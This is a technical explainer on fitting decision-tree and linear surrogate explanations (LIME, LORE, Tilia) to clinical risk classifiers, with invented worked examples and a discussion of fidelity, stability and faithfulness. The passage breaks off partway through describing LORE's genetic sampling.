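# Decision-tree surrogates for single predictions of clinical classifiers: how they are fitted and how faithful they are

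## What a local surrogate explanation is

A local surrogate explanation is a simple model that approximates a complicated one for inputs close to a single case. People read the simple model to find out why the complicated model gave its answer for that case. The simple model is usually a weighted sum of a few features of the case, but it can also be a small decision tree. The approach spread after 2016, when LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) made it easy to apply to almost any classifier. In medicine, *Gallstone disease classification using SLOA-optimized CatBoost classifier with explainable AI* applies LIME to a model that detects gallstone disease.

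Suppose a hospital classifier takes forty values from a patient's record and returns a 31% risk of transfer to intensive care within two days. For most of the staff this classifier is a black box, because they can query it but can't see how it reaches its result. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, notes that a model is a black box either because its function is too complicated for any human to understand or because a company keeps it secret. The doctor would want to know which of the forty values raised the estimate. If a nurse has just reported that the patient was confused overnight, the doctor would also want to know whether the score already includes this, to avoid counting the confusion twice or ignoring it. Rudin describes the same problem in American courts, where the COMPAS score for predicting reoffending leaves out the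 seriousness of the current crime. Judges have to account for it themselves, possibly without knowing that it is missing.

The doctor would also want to notice when the reason for a prediction is absurd. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), the paper that introduced LIME, mentions a dataset in which the patient's ID number correlated heavily with the outcome. A classifier trained on it could do well in testing and fail on new patients, and a list of reasons with "patient ID" near the top would reveal the problem. In the paper's own example, a model predicts flu, and the explanation lists sneezing and headache as evidence for it and the absence of fatigue as evidence against. The doctor then decides whether that is a sensible basis for the prediction.

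### Trees, local and global

A decision tree is a branching series of yes/no questions about a case. An invented tree for the hospital patient might check whether lactate is above 2 mmol/L, then whether the patient is over 70, and end in a final group, or leaf, labeled "high risk". Every path from the top of the tree to a leaf can be read as an if-then rule (Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, 2018, *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models*), so the tree's reason for this patient's label is "lactate above 2 and age over 70".

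The tree's other paths are also useful because they contain counterfactuals, which are changes to the patient's values that would change the prediction. *Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems* (Guidotti, Pedreschi and colleagues, 2018) uses them in a method called LORE. In its worked example, a 22-year-old clerk with an income of 800 applies for a loan, and the tree predicts a denial. Four paths in the tree lead to approval. Two require two changes and the other two require only one (an income above 900 or a different job), so LORE reports the two that require one. These counterfactuals hold for the tree but may not hold for the classifier, which can be checked by querying it with the altered case. LORE's evaluation includes that check.

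*Interpreting Random Forests* (2026) gives the usual definition of a *surrogate*, an interpretable model that approximates a complex one, and adds the usual condition that people may read it in place of the complex model if the two are similar enough. A global surrogate has to be similar for all patients, while a local surrogate only has to be similar near one patient. This is much easier because a boundary between "high risk" and "low risk" that is complicated overall can still look simple close up. However, the explanation holds only near that patient. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that features that matter overall may not matter for a given case, and vice versa.

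Guidotti and colleagues compared local and global trees on public data about loan applicants, defendants and census respondents. The global trees were 6 to 12 questions deep, while the local ones averaged between 4 and 5. On the loan applicants, the global tree scored 0.571 for agreement with the classifier and the local trees scored 0.988. That gap somewhat overstates the local trees' advantage, because each was scored on the artificial neighbours used to build it, while the global tree was scored on the whole test set. In the fairer comparison, on the explained person alone, the local trees matched the classifier 92.5% of the time and the global tree 88.0%.

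### How LIME works

LIME first rewrites the case as a list of components that a person can understand, each either present or absent. For the flu patient, these would include "sneezing" and "headache".

1. Make perturbed copies of the case by keeping a random selection of its components and switching the rest off. The number kept is also random.
2. Translate each copy back into the form the classifier expects, and query the classifier for its score.
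3. Give each copy a weight according to how close it is to the original case.
4. Fit a simple model to the weighted copies, with the classifier's scores as the answers to reproduce.

The simple model is fitted to the classifier's outputs, right or wrong, and not to patients' true outcomes. LIME is called "model-agnostic" because it doesn't need access to the classifier's internal workings. The computing time depends on the number of copies and how long the classifier takes to score each one. Ribeiro and colleagues explained a prediction from a forest of 1,000 trees with 5,000 copies in under three seconds on a 2016 laptop.

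Formally, the explanation for a case x is

ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)

Here f is the classifier and g is a candidate surrogate from a family G of simple models, such as all linear models or all decision trees. The loss L grows as g departs from f on the perturbed copies, each weighted by πₓ, and Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity. "Argmin" means that LIME picks the g with the smallest sum of loss and penalty. The formula therefore trades off matching the classifier against staying readable, and most practical disputes about surrogates are about how to make that trade-off.

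The weight and the loss have these forms in the 2016 paper:

πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

The sum runs over the perturbed copies. Each copy appears twice, as z in the classifier's own format and as z′ in the present-or-absent format that the surrogate takes as input. D is a distance, and σ is the kernel width, which sets how fast the weight falls with distance. With σ = 1, a copy identical to the patient has weight 1, a copy at distance 1 has weight 0.37, and one at distance 2 has 0.018. So an error of 0.1 on a copy at distance 0.5 adds more to the sum (0.0078) than an error of 0.5 on a copy at distance 2 (0.0046). LIME uses this weighting to make the surrogate local, since distant copies stay in the data but have little effect on the fit. The choice of σ therefore determines how close a copy must be to count as near the patient.

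Ribeiro and colleagues used sparse linear models as surrogates, meaning weighted sums with only a few non-zero weights. Their Ω is zero if the model uses at most K components and infinite if it uses more, which makes K a hard limit. Finding the best such model exactly is computationally intractable, so they first selected K components with the lasso (a form of regression that pushes most weights to zero) and then fitted the weights by least squares. The resulting explanation is a short list of features, each with a positive or negative weight.

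The framework also allows decision trees as G, with tree depth as Ω. The same paper mentions this option but reports no experiments with tree surrogates, and it leaves a comparison of explanation types with real users to future work. It does note that if the classifier is highly non-linear even close to the patient, there may be no faithful linear explanation. Body temperature is a medical example, since both a fever and an abnormally low temperature can be signs of severe infection. A single linear weight on temperature can't represent risk that rises in both directions, but a tree can split at 38 °C and then at 36 °C.

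*Tilia* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the linear model in LIME's fourth step with a shallow tree that predicts the classifier's score. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) counts an ordinary decision tree among the traditional surrogates it tries to improve on. Most of the evidence about local surrogates still comes from linear ones.

Later studies also compare against SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. SHAP starts from the classifier's average prediction, adds the patient's feature values one at a time, and records how much each one changes the prediction. Averaging a feature's changes over every possible order gives its Shapley value, a concept from game theory. The Shapley values and the average prediction add up exactly to the classifier's output for that patient. One version, Kernel SHAP,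 computes these values with a weighted linear regression much like LIME's. *Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data* (2025) reports that both methods minimise a squared error and differ in the kernel that weights the samples.

### Fidelity, hit, stability and faithfulness

Researchers judge surrogates by a few measures with similar names, and they do not always use the names in the same way. Ribeiro and colleagues, for instance, call a surrogate "locally faithful" when it behaves like the classifier near the patient. Most later writers would call this property fidelity.

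Fidelity is how closely the surrogate's outputs match the classifier's on a stated set of cases. For risk scores, it is usually measured by R², which is one minus the ratio of the surrogate's squared error to that of a baseline that always predicts the average score. An R² of 1 means a perfect match, and 0 means the surrogate is no better than the baseline. Li and colleagues compute it on the perturbed copies. For labels, fidelity is the share of cases on which the two models agree, or a similar measure. Simple agreement can mislead when one label is much more common. If the classifier labels 95 of 100 synthetic patients low risk, a surrogate that labels everyone low risk agrees on 95% of them but explains nothing. LORE avoids this by generating half its neighbours with the same decision as the explained case and half with the opposite one, and by scoring with F1. This score combines the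 share of the surrogate's positives that the classifier also labels positive with the share of the classifier's positives that the surrogate also labels positive.

Hit is narrower than fidelity. It is 1 if the surrogate gives the explained patient the same label as the classifier and 0 if it doesn't. On the loan applicants, LORE's average fidelity was 0.988 and its average hit was 0.925, so the tree mislabelled about one person in thirteen, either while matching the classifier almost perfectly on the neighbours or because it fitted badly overall. In those cases the tree's reasons are of little use, because they are reasons for a different decision. SHAP cannot fail in this way, since its credits add up to the classifier's output by construction. Anyone showing a tree to a clinician could check its hit first, which takes little computation.

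An explanation method is stable if repeated runs on one patient, or runs on near-identical patients, give the same explanation. Repeated runs can differ because the perturbed copies are random. Li and colleagues ran LIME twice with every random seed fixed and got identical explanations, but when they used different seeds for the copies, the importance of the features changed from run to run. They measured stability by the mean pairwise Jaccard distance over five runs, where a lower distance is better. The Jaccard distance between two sets of features is one minus the fraction of their combined features that they share. If one explanation uses lactate, age and blood pressure and another uses lactate, age and creatinine, they share two features out of four, so the distance is 0.5. Two trees with the same features but quite different cut-offs would have a distance of zero, which matters if the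 clinician is going to act on the cut-offs.

Other studies use stability measures on which higher scores are better. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* takes the average cosine similarity between runs, where 1 is best, and finds that both the linear and the ordinary tree surrogate often come close to 1. It partly attributes this to the surrogates' inflexibility. That seems right, and it is a reason for caution about stability measures in general, because a method that gave every patient the same explanation would be perfectly stable.

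Faithfulness is the hardest of the four and the one the doctor cares about. An explanation is faithful if it names the features and conditions that the classifier really uses for this patient. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define it as accuracy about the model's true reasoning process and separate it from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (2022) similarly requires an explanation both to make sense to its user and to reflect the model accurately. Jacovi and Goldberg think human judgement should therefore play no part in testing faithfulness, because someone who could tell whether the explanation was right would not need it. They imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong.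 Users would soon make better decisions with it, even though all its explanations would be false.

A common way to measure faithfulness is to take a classifier whose important features are known and count how many of them the explanation recovers. Li and colleagues do this with the ten features that matter most to the classifier overall. This is a reasonable proxy, but a loose one for a local method, since a feature can be in the overall top ten and play no part in a particular patient's score. Jacovi and Goldberg argue against treating faithfulness as all or nothing, because any explanation simpler than the model loses something and so will disagree with the model on some input. They prefer to ask how faithful a method is for a given model, region of inputs or single case.

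### High fidelity without faithfulness

Fidelity is easy to compute, but it does not guarantee faithfulness. Suppose the hospital classifier flags a patient whenever creatinine, a blood marker of kidney function, is above some threshold. Among the patients in the neighbourhood, urea, another such marker, rises and falls exactly with creatinine, and the fitted tree happens to split on urea. The tree agrees with the classifier on every patient, so its fidelity is perfect and its hit is 1. If the fitting procedure always breaks ties the same way, its stability is perfect too. The explanation is still wrong, because the classifier uses creatinine. A doctor who knows that this patient's urea is high because of a stomach bleed, which raises urea without raising creatinine, might reasonably discount the score, even though the bleed did not affect it.

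*How do I fool you?* (Lakkaraju and Bastani, 2019) shows with a small example that a surrogate can have perfect fidelity while using none of the classifier's inputs. Let x₁ be a random number from a normal distribution and let x₂ always equal x₁. The classifier outputs 1 when x₂ ≥ 0, and the surrogate outputs 1 when x₁ ≥ 0, so they agree on every case that can occur.

Correlations in real data are weaker than that, but they are often strong enough for an explanation to match a classifier while leaving out features it uses. The same researchers built a bail classifier that used race and gender, then fitted explanations that omitted both. Two of these explanations agreed with the classifier on 97.3% and 98.2% of held-out defendants. When law students were asked whether they would deploy the model, 9.1% of those who saw the classifier said yes, against 88% of those who saw the second explanation,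 which mentioned earlier jail terms and missed court dates instead. Only about ten people saw each version, but a gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance.

An explanation can also include a feature that the classifier doesn't use. In Rudin's example, ProPublica journalists fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that the model depended on race, and concluded that COMPAS did too. But COMPAS may depend only on age and criminal history, which correlate with race. Rudin would call such models summaries of predictions rather than explanations.

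One can find out how the classifier uses the two blood tests by giving it a made-up patient with high creatinine and normal urea and seeing what it predicts. LIME routinely generates such patients because it alters features separately, although some of them have combinations of values that no real patient could have.

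## How a decision tree is fitted to the classifier's answers

Statisticians have long used decision trees to predict what will happen to patients. *An Introduction to Recursive Partitioning Using the RPART Routines* (Therneau and Atkinson, 2023) gives an example with 168 people in cardiac arrest, of whom paramedics revived 24. The tree could split on any of fourteen facts about each patient, including age, sex and the time from the attack to first care. The final tree used three: the heart's initial rhythm, the response to defibrillation and the response to drugs. These divided the patients into four groups. Paramedics revived 20 of 25 patients in one group and none of 100 in another.

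A surrogate tree is fitted by the same procedure, but to the classifier's answers instead of the patients' outcomes. The fit uses the patients in the neighbourhood, most of whom are usually synthetic (the next section covers where they come from).

### Choosing the first split

Take eight invented patients, all with equal weight. The last column is the hospital classifier's estimate of the risk of transfer to intensive care.

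| Patient | Lactate (mmol/L) | Systolic pressure (mmHg) | Classifier's risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 120 | 0.1 |
| B | 1.5 | 90 | 0.2 |
| C | 1.5 | 125 | 0.1 |
| D | 2.0 | 100 | 0.2 |
| E | 2.5 | 120 | 0.5 |
| F | 3.0 | 115 | 0.5 |
| G | 3.0 | 95 | 0.8 |
| H | 3.5 | 90 | 0.8 |

The patient whose prediction needs explaining has a lactate of 3.0, a pressure of 95 and a risk of 0.8, the same as patient G.

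A tree with no questions has to predict the same risk for everyone, and the best choice is the average, 0.4. Subtracting 0.4 from each patient's risk, squaring the results and adding them up gives a total squared error of 0.60. Each split should reduce this error as much as possible.

The program first lists the possible splits. It sorts the distinct values of each feature and places a cut-off between each pair of neighbours, normally halfway. Lactate and pressure each have six distinct values here, so each has five cut-offs, making ten candidate splits. For each candidate, the program divides the patients into two groups, predicts the group's average for every patient in it and adds up the squared errors again.

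| Lactate cut-off | Error left | Pressure cut-off | Error left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 0.497 | 92.5 | 0.573 |
| 1.75 | 0.259 | 97.5 | 0.408 |
| 2.25 | 0.100 | 107.5 | 0.520 |
| 2.75 | 0.168 | 117.5 | 0.467 |
| 3.25 | 0.417 | 122.5 | 0.497 |

The best split is lactate at 2.25. It puts A to D in one group, with an average of 0.15 and an error of 0.01, and E to H in the other, with an average of 0.65 and an error of 0.09.

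scikit-learn's *Decision Trees*, the user guide to the tree programs in a popular Python library, gives the general criterion:

G = (n_left / n) · H(left) + (n_right / n) · H(right)

Here n is the number of patients before the split, n_left and n_right are the numbers in the two groups, and H measures how mixed a group is. For risk scores, H is usually the average squared distance from the group's mean. The split at 2.25 gives 4/8 × 0.0025 + 4/8 × 0.0225 = 0.0125, which is the 0.10 in the table divided by eight patients. Dividing every candidate's error by the same number doesn't change which split has the lowest error.

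A little algebra shows what the criterion rewards. The error that a split removes equals

(n_left · n_right / n) · (mean_left − mean_right)²

For a split on lactate at 2.25, this is (4 × 4 / 8) × (0.15 − 0.65)² = 0.50, and for a split on pressure at 97.5, it is (3 × 5 / 8) × (0.60 − 0.28)² = 0.192. So a good split produces two groups with very different average risks, preferably with neither group tiny.

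In a local surrogate the patients usually have unequal weights, because LIME gives more weight to copies near the explained patient. Weighted sums then replace the plain ones:

m = Σ wᵢyᵢ / Σ wᵢ  and  error = Σ wᵢ(yᵢ − m)²

Here yᵢ is the classifier's risk for patient i, wᵢ is that patient's weight, and m is the group's weighted mean. Suppose patient G has weight 1, H has 0.9, F has 0.6 and E has 0.5. The mean of the high-lactate group rises from 0.65 to 0.69 because the patients closest to the patient whose prediction is being explained have higher risks.

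Unlike LIME's usual linear surrogate, a tree doesn't need features on a common scale, because its choice of groups depends only on the order of each feature's values. Pressure in mmHg gives the same groups as pressure rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Li and colleagues therefore give their trees the original values, which keeps the cut-offs in units a reader knows.

### Repeating the split

The program then lists candidate splits again for each half, using only the patients in that half. In the low-lactate half, a pressure threshold of 110 separates B and D (0.2) from A and C (0.1). In the high-lactate half, a pressure threshold of 105 separates G and H (0.8) from E and F (0.5). Each leaf predicts the mean of the classifier's answers for its patients, and the total error is 0.

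| Leaf | Patients | Predicted risk |
|---|---|---|
| Lactate above 2.25, pressure 105 or lower | G, H | 0.8 |
| Lactate above 2.25, pressure above 105 | E, F | 0.5 |
| Lactate 2.25 or lower, pressure 110 or lower | B, D | 0.2 |
| Lactate 2.25 or lower, pressure above 110 | A, C | 0.1 |

In this example the program stops because there is no error left. In practice it stops earlier, when it reaches a limit on depth or group size.

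The cut-offs look more precise than they are. In the high-lactate half, G has a pressure of 95, F has 115, and nobody is in between. Any cut-off between those values would fit equally well, and 105 is just the midpoint. The classifier itself may change its answer at 97, at 114, or gradually over the whole range.

The procedure is also greedy, so it takes the best split at each step and never reconsiders it. According to the scikit-learn documentation, such a method can't guarantee the best overall tree, but an exact search is generally too slow. Greedy search has particular trouble when two features matter only in combination. Suppose a classifier gives a risk of 0.8 to patients on insulin with low glucose and to patients off insulin with high glucose, and 0.1 to everyone else. If the four groups are the same size, splitting on insulin leaves an average of 0.45 on both sides, and so does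 splitting on glucose. Neither split alone reduces the error, although the two together would eliminate it. The program that Therneau and Atkinson describe stops when no split brings an improvement, so it would predict 0.45 for every patient. A linear surrogate would fail too, since both its weights would be zero. In a real neighbourhood the groups would never balance exactly, and chance differences in sampling would decide the first split.

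### Fitting to yes/no labels

Some methods, such as LORE, fit the tree to the classifier's decisions instead of its scores. LORE gives each neighbour the label that the classifier assigns and grows an ordinary classification tree. Classification trees usually measure how mixed a group is by its Gini impurity, which for two labels is 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of the group labelled high risk. It is 0 when all the labels agree and largest when they split evenly.

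Choosing splits by counting wrong labels can miss useful ones. Therneau and Atkinson imagine a group in which 80% of patients have one label, and a split that produces one subgroup where 54% have that label and another where all of them do. Both subgroups still get the majority label, so the number of errors doesn't change, even though the split has found a subgroup in which nearly half the patients have the rarer label. The split does lower Gini impurity.

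With two labels coded as 0 and 1, the Gini impurity is twice the variance of the labels, so minimising squared error on them would give the same splits. The loss of information comes from rounding the scores to labels before fitting.

Suppose the hospital's alarm goes off at a risk of 0.5 or higher. E, F, G and H become "high risk" and the rest become "low risk". Splitting lactate at 2.25 now separates the labels perfectly, so the tree stops after one question, and the explanation for our patient is "lactate above 2.25". The explanation leaves out pressure, although F and G have the same lactate and the classifier gives them risks of 0.5 and 0.8. The tree agrees with the classifier's label for every patient, so an agreement score wouldn't reveal the omission.

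If the alarm threshold is raised to 0.6, only G and H are high risk, and lactate at 2.75 and pressure at 97.5 tie for the first split. Depending on how the program breaks the tie, the patient's rule is either "lactate above 2.75 and pressure 105 or lower" or "pressure 97.5 or lower and lactate above 2.25". The explanation has changed with the threshold, although the classifier's scores are the same. A tree fitted to the scores wouldn't depend on the threshold.

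*LIMEtree* (2020) similarly notes that with several classes, a class that wins by 49% to 48% gets the same label as one that wins with 98%. The leaves of a label tree can report the share of their patients with each label, but this doesn't recover the classifier's risk. A leaf of twenty patients who all scored 0.51 would show a share of 100%.

Some systems return only an alert, so there are no scores to fit. A doctor may also want to know only why the alert was raised, and the shorter tree fitted to alerts explains this with fewer conditions. If scores are available, though, it is better to fit the tree to them and then apply the alert threshold to its leaves.

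For a classifier that predicts several outcomes, such as discharge, a ward bed or intensive care, the published version of the method, *LIMETREE* (2025), fits a single tree whose leaves hold a probability for every outcome. It does this because separate trees for each outcome may split on different features and contradict each other. Its loss adds the squared errors for all the outcomes and halves the total, so that the error for one patient is at most 1. The error reaches 1 when the classifier is certain of one outcome and the tree is certain of another.

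### Reading the rule and the counterfactuals

The explanation for our patient starts with the path to the leaf. Lactate is above 2.25 and pressure is 105 or lower, so the tree predicts 0.8, which matches the classifier's prediction.

LORE takes its counterfactuals from the other leaves and keeps those that need the fewest changes. Our patient would reach the 0.5 leaf if the pressure rose above 105. The patient would reach the 0.2 leaf if lactate fell to 2.25 or lower, because a pressure of 95 already meets that leaf's other condition, "110 or lower". The 0.1 leaf needs two changes, so LORE drops it. A doctor could then read: "The score is 0.8 because lactate is above 2.25 and pressure is 105 or lower. With pressure above 105 it would be 0.5, and with lactate at 2.25 or lower it would be 0.2."

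Fitting a tree to scores requires deciding how large a drop in score is worth reporting. LORE avoids this choice because its trees predict one of two decisions, and any leaf with the other decision is a counterfactual.

*Contrastive Explanations with Local Foil Trees* (2018) uses a different search. Its tree separates one class, called the foil, from all the others, and it compares the patient's leaf with the closest foil leaf. The explanation is the set of conditions that lead to the foil leaf but not to the patient's. If the foil is "no alarm" and the alarm threshold is 0.6, the closest foil leaf in our tree is the 0.5 leaf, next to the patient's own, so the explanation is about pressure. It leaves out the lactate counterfactual, which also takes a single change and lowers the score much further. I expect most doctors would want both.

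Counterfactuals are less reliable than the rule they come with. LORE turns each one into a concrete altered case by moving the value just past the cut-off. Guidotti and colleagues found that, averaged over three datasets and several kinds of classifier, the tree agreed with the classifier on 96.2% of the explained people but only 58.8% of the altered cases. So in about four altered cases out of ten, the tree wrongly predicted that the classifier's decision would change. This is probably partly because the position of the cut-offs is arbitrary. If our classifier actually changes its answer at a pressure of 112, a patient with a pressure of 106 still gets 0.8. Because counterfactuals fail this often, a program should always check them against the classifier before showing them to anyone.

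Even a correct counterfactual describes only how the score would change. If a doctor gives a drug that raises the patient's blood pressure to 110, the score may fall to 0.5 while the infection that caused the low pressure continues unchanged.

The path can also contain conditions that don't affect the prediction. For example, a tree might predict "high risk" for everyone with a pressure of 100 or lower, but test lactate first and, if lactate is above 2, age. It also predicts "high risk" for people over 70 with a lactate above 2. A 60-year-old with a lactate of 3 and a pressure of 95 follows the path "lactate above 2, age 70 or lower, pressure 100 or lower". The low pressure alone is enough for the prediction, but a doctor could easily and wrongly conclude that being 70 or younger contributed to the high risk.

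*On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* (2022) found paths with redundant features in trees from textbooks and research papers. In one tree from a program designed to produce small, readable trees, 60% of the features on a path were redundant. The paper also proves that for some functions even the smallest possible tree has redundant paths, so fitting a better tree doesn't always remove the redundancy. Instead, a program can shorten the rule after the tree is fitted. It drops a feature and checks whether every leaf the patient could then reach has the same prediction. If so, the feature can be left out.

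*LIMETREE* lists other kinds of explanation that a tree offers: the drawing of the tree itself, answers to what-if questions, and examples from the same leaf. For our patient, the examples would be G and H. Doctors may find comparable patients easier to judge than cut-offs, but if the patients are synthetic, the display needs to make that clear.

### Compared with a linear surrogate

A least-squares fit of a linear surrogate to the same eight patients gives

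risk = −0.025 + 0.294 × lactate − 0.0022 × pressure

This leaves a squared error of 0.068, compared with 0.10 for the tree with one question and 0 for the tree with two levels. According to the weights, a higher lactate raises the risk and a higher pressure lowers it. The sizes of the weights aren't directly comparable, because one is per mmol/L and the other is per mmHg. Over the full range of the data, lactate changes the prediction by 0.74 and pressure by 0.08.

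For our patient, the linear surrogate predicts 0.65, while the classifier's score is 0.8. The surrogate also understates the effect of pressure. F and G have the same lactate and differ by 20 mmHg in pressure. The classifier's scores for them differ by 0.3, but the surrogate predicts a difference of 0.04. In each half of the data, patients with low pressure also tend to have higher lactate, so the surrogate's steep lactate weight accounts for most of the effect of pressure. The surrogate also has only one weight for pressure, so it cannot represent that pressure changes the classifier's score by 0.3 when lactate is high and by 0.1 when it is low. The tree can, because it has a separate pressure question for each half.

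Li and colleagues write the two surrogates side by side:

linear: g(x) = w₀ + Σ wᵢxᵢ

tree: g(x) = Σ cⱼ · 1{x is in Rⱼ}

Here xᵢ is the patient's value for feature i and wᵢ is that feature's weight. Rⱼ is the region of patients in leaf j, cⱼ is the leaf's mean, and 1{…} equals 1 if the patient is in that region and 0 otherwise. Only one term in the tree's sum is ever non-zero, so the tree's output is constant within each leaf and can jump between leaves, while a linear surrogate's output changes at a constant rate with each feature.

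The invented example favours the tree because the classifier's risk changes in steps. If the risk rose in a straight line with lactate, the linear surrogate would match it exactly, and a tree with four equal steps would leave 1/16 of the variance unexplained. The steps would also be misleading. Our tree predicts the same risk at a lactate of 3.5 as at 2.3, but a fall from 0.8 to 0.2 between 2.3 and 2.2. Few clinical classifiers behave like that, so a cut-off is best read as the rough location of a change.

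The linear surrogate above predicts a risk of 1.10 for a lactate of 4.5 and a pressure of 90. *LIMETREE* points out that such a number may confuse people who expect a probability. A tree fitted to one score can't predict a risk above 1, because its predictions are averages of scores between 0 and 1.

For data in tables, LIME often replaces the slope with ranges. It divides each number into ranges and records whether each copy falls in the same range as the patient. The weight then belongs to a condition such as "lactate between 2 and 3.2", which looks more like part of a rule. LIME sets these ranges before it fits anything to the classifier's answers, whereas a tree's cut-offs are fitted to those answers.

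Guidotti and colleagues compared the two kinds of explanation for one loan applicant. LIME gave the length of the loan a weight of 0.11, so a longer loan would on average have moved the prediction by 0.11 towards the other decision. LORE produced a rule with four conditions, including a credit amount above 836 and a critical credit history, and two counterfactuals that each changed one condition. Guidotti and colleagues found the rule easier to follow, and I agree for this example, but they left tests with users to future work.

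### Importance scores and the missing sign

A tree can also rank features, which people often want instead of a rule. According to scikit-learn's *sklearn.tree.DecisionTreeRegressor*, a feature's importance is the total reduction in error from its splits, rescaled so that the importances of all the features sum to 1. This is also called Gini importance, even when the tree minimises squared error. In the example, the lactate split removed 0.50 of the original error of 0.60, and the two pressure splits removed 0.01 and 0.09, so lactate has an importance of 0.83 and pressure 0.17.

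Splitting can't increase the squared error, so these scores are never negative. They show that both features matter but not that high lactate and low pressure raise the risk. Some features, such as body temperature, have no single direction, because both extremes can raise the risk.

The scores are also computed over the whole tree, including branches our patient does not follow. A small part of pressure's 0.17, for example, comes from the low-lactate half. In a deeper tree, a feature could get most of its importance from such branches.

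Features that duplicate each other are a further problem, because the tree that split on urea instead of creatinine would give creatinine an importance of zero. Therneau and Atkinson's program partly corrects this with backup splits, which approximate the main split using another feature. (The program's term is "surrogate splits", which is unrelated to surrogate models.) In their data on 146 men with prostate cancer, the first split is on tumour grade, and the best backup is the Gleason score, another way of grading the tumour. The backup sends 126 men to the same side as the main split, whereas sending everyone to the larger side would match it for 85. The Gleason score therefore gets (126 − 85) / (146 − 85), or 67%, of that split's importance, even though it never appears in the tree. With creatinine and urea, this would alert the doctor to both tests but wouldn't show which one the classifier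 uses.

Tilia, the method of Li and colleagues, is meant to restore the missing sign. It computes importance scores for every class the classifier can predict, then keeps the scores for the predicted class positive and makes those for all other classes negative. Next, it sorts the scores into bins. A positive score becomes 1 if it is at or below the median of the positive scores and 2 if it is above. Negative scores become −1 or −2 in the same way, and a score of zero stays 0.

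With two classes, the score for "low risk" is one minus the score for "high risk", so trees fitted to either score have the same splits and importances. For our patient, who is predicted to be high risk, Tilia would report lactate 2 and pressure 1 for "high risk", and lactate −2 and pressure −1 for "low risk". These signs happen to be correct, because both of the patient's values raise the risk.

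Patient D has a lactate of 2.0, a pressure of 100 and a risk of 0.2. The predicted class is "low risk", so Tilia would report lactate 2 and pressure 1 for "low risk". A reader would take this to mean that both values lowered the risk. But the sign for pressure is wrong, because the average risk among low-lactate patients is 0.15, and D's low pressure raised it by putting D in the leaf with a risk of 0.2.

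The correction can't avoid such errors because it ignores whether a feature's value raised or lowered the score. It gives every feature the same sign within a class, based only on whether the classifier predicted that class. The sign is a useful reminder of which class the scores refer to, but a reader shouldn't interpret it like the sign of a LIME weight. The correction also makes the method appear more stable. Across repeated runs, a linear weight close to zero can flip between plus and minus, while Tilia's signs stay fixed as long as the classifier's prediction does. Li and colleagues measure stability on these binned scores, so the trees have an advantage there that doesn't come from better explanations.

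The averages along a patient's path through the tree show whether each feature on the path raised or lowered the risk. For our patient the average risk is 0.40 at the top, 0.65 after the lactate question and 0.80 after the pressure question, so lactate added 0.25 and pressure added 0.15. For patient D the averages are 0.40, 0.15 and 0.20, so lactate subtracted 0.25 and pressure added 0.05, which is the right sign. The amounts depend on the order of the questions. If the tree had split first on pressure at 97.5 and then on lactate at 2.25, our patient's averages would have been 0.40, 0.60 and 0.80, and each feature would have added 0.20. SHAP deals with this by averaging over every order.

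## How the patients used to fit the tree are made

The worked example started with eight patients, but a real program has to find or make its own. The choice of patients matters because the tree is built only from the classifier's answers for them.

The tree can be fitted to the real patients most like the one whose prediction is being explained, but there may be very few of them. The classifier may also give them all the same prediction, in which case no split reduces the error and the tree gives no explanation. Panigutti, Perotti and Pedreschi (2020), in *Doctor XAI*, compared trees fitted to real neighbours with trees fitted to synthetic patients made from those neighbours. The trees fitted to synthetic patients usually matched the classifier better, but the test cases were also synthetic, which gave those trees an advantage.

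Most methods therefore make at least some synthetic patients and ask the classifier to score them. They differ in how they make them.

### Drawing each feature separately

The standard LIME software for tables of data works as follows:

1. Divide each numerical feature into four ranges, so that each range holds a quarter of the training patients.
2. For each synthetic patient, pick one range per feature at random, then a value inside that range. For a feature with categories, such as blood group, pick each category as often as it occurs in the training data.
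3. Query the classifier for the risk of each synthetic patient.
4. Compare each synthetic patient with the real one, feature by feature. Record a 1 where the range or category is the same and a 0 where it differs. More zeros mean a lower weight.

By default, the software makes 5,000 synthetic patients. The first three steps don't depend on the patient whose prediction needs explaining, so an 80-year-old with sepsis and a 25-year-old with a sprained ankle get synthetic patients from the same distribution. Only the comparison in the fourth step makes the result local.

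With its default settings, LIME for tables comes close to an unweighted fit over the whole training population, because its weights hardly distinguish near synthetic patients from far ones. Suppose the hospital classifier's forty features are all numerical. A synthetic patient then has a one-in-four chance of matching the real one on each feature, so on average it differs on thirty. The software takes the number of differing features as D², sets the kernel width σ to 0.75 × √40, or 4.74, and uses the square root of the weight formula given earlier. A synthetic patient that differs on 30 features gets a weight of 0.51. More than nine in ten differ on between 25 and 35 features, so their weights lie between 0.57 and 0.46. If the user switches off the ranges, the software can also draw numerical values around the patient's own, which makes the sample much more local.

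The software draws each feature independently, so abnormal values that normally occur together rarely coincide. Suppose the classifier raises an alarm only when lactate, heart rate and white cell count are all in the top quarter. The three often rise together in septic patients, but independent draws put them all in the top quarter only once in 64 times, so about 78 of the 5,000 synthetic patients would trigger the alarm. Guidotti and colleagues made a related objection to LIME, that it generates random copies without accounting for how the classifier's decisions are distributed among them.

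### Evolving patients on both sides of the decision

LORE avoids this imbalance by taking half its neighbours from each side of the decision. It finds them with a genetic algorithm, a search that repeatedly alters a population of candidates and keeps those with the best scores. For our patient, whose risk of 0.8 triggers the alarm, it looks for half of the neighbours like this:

1. Start with identical copies of the patient.
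2. Score every copy and select those with the highest scores.
3. With probability 0.5, let pairs of copies swap their values for some features.
4. With probability 0.2, change a copy by replacing some of its values with random draws from those features' distributions.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for ten generations and return the best copies.

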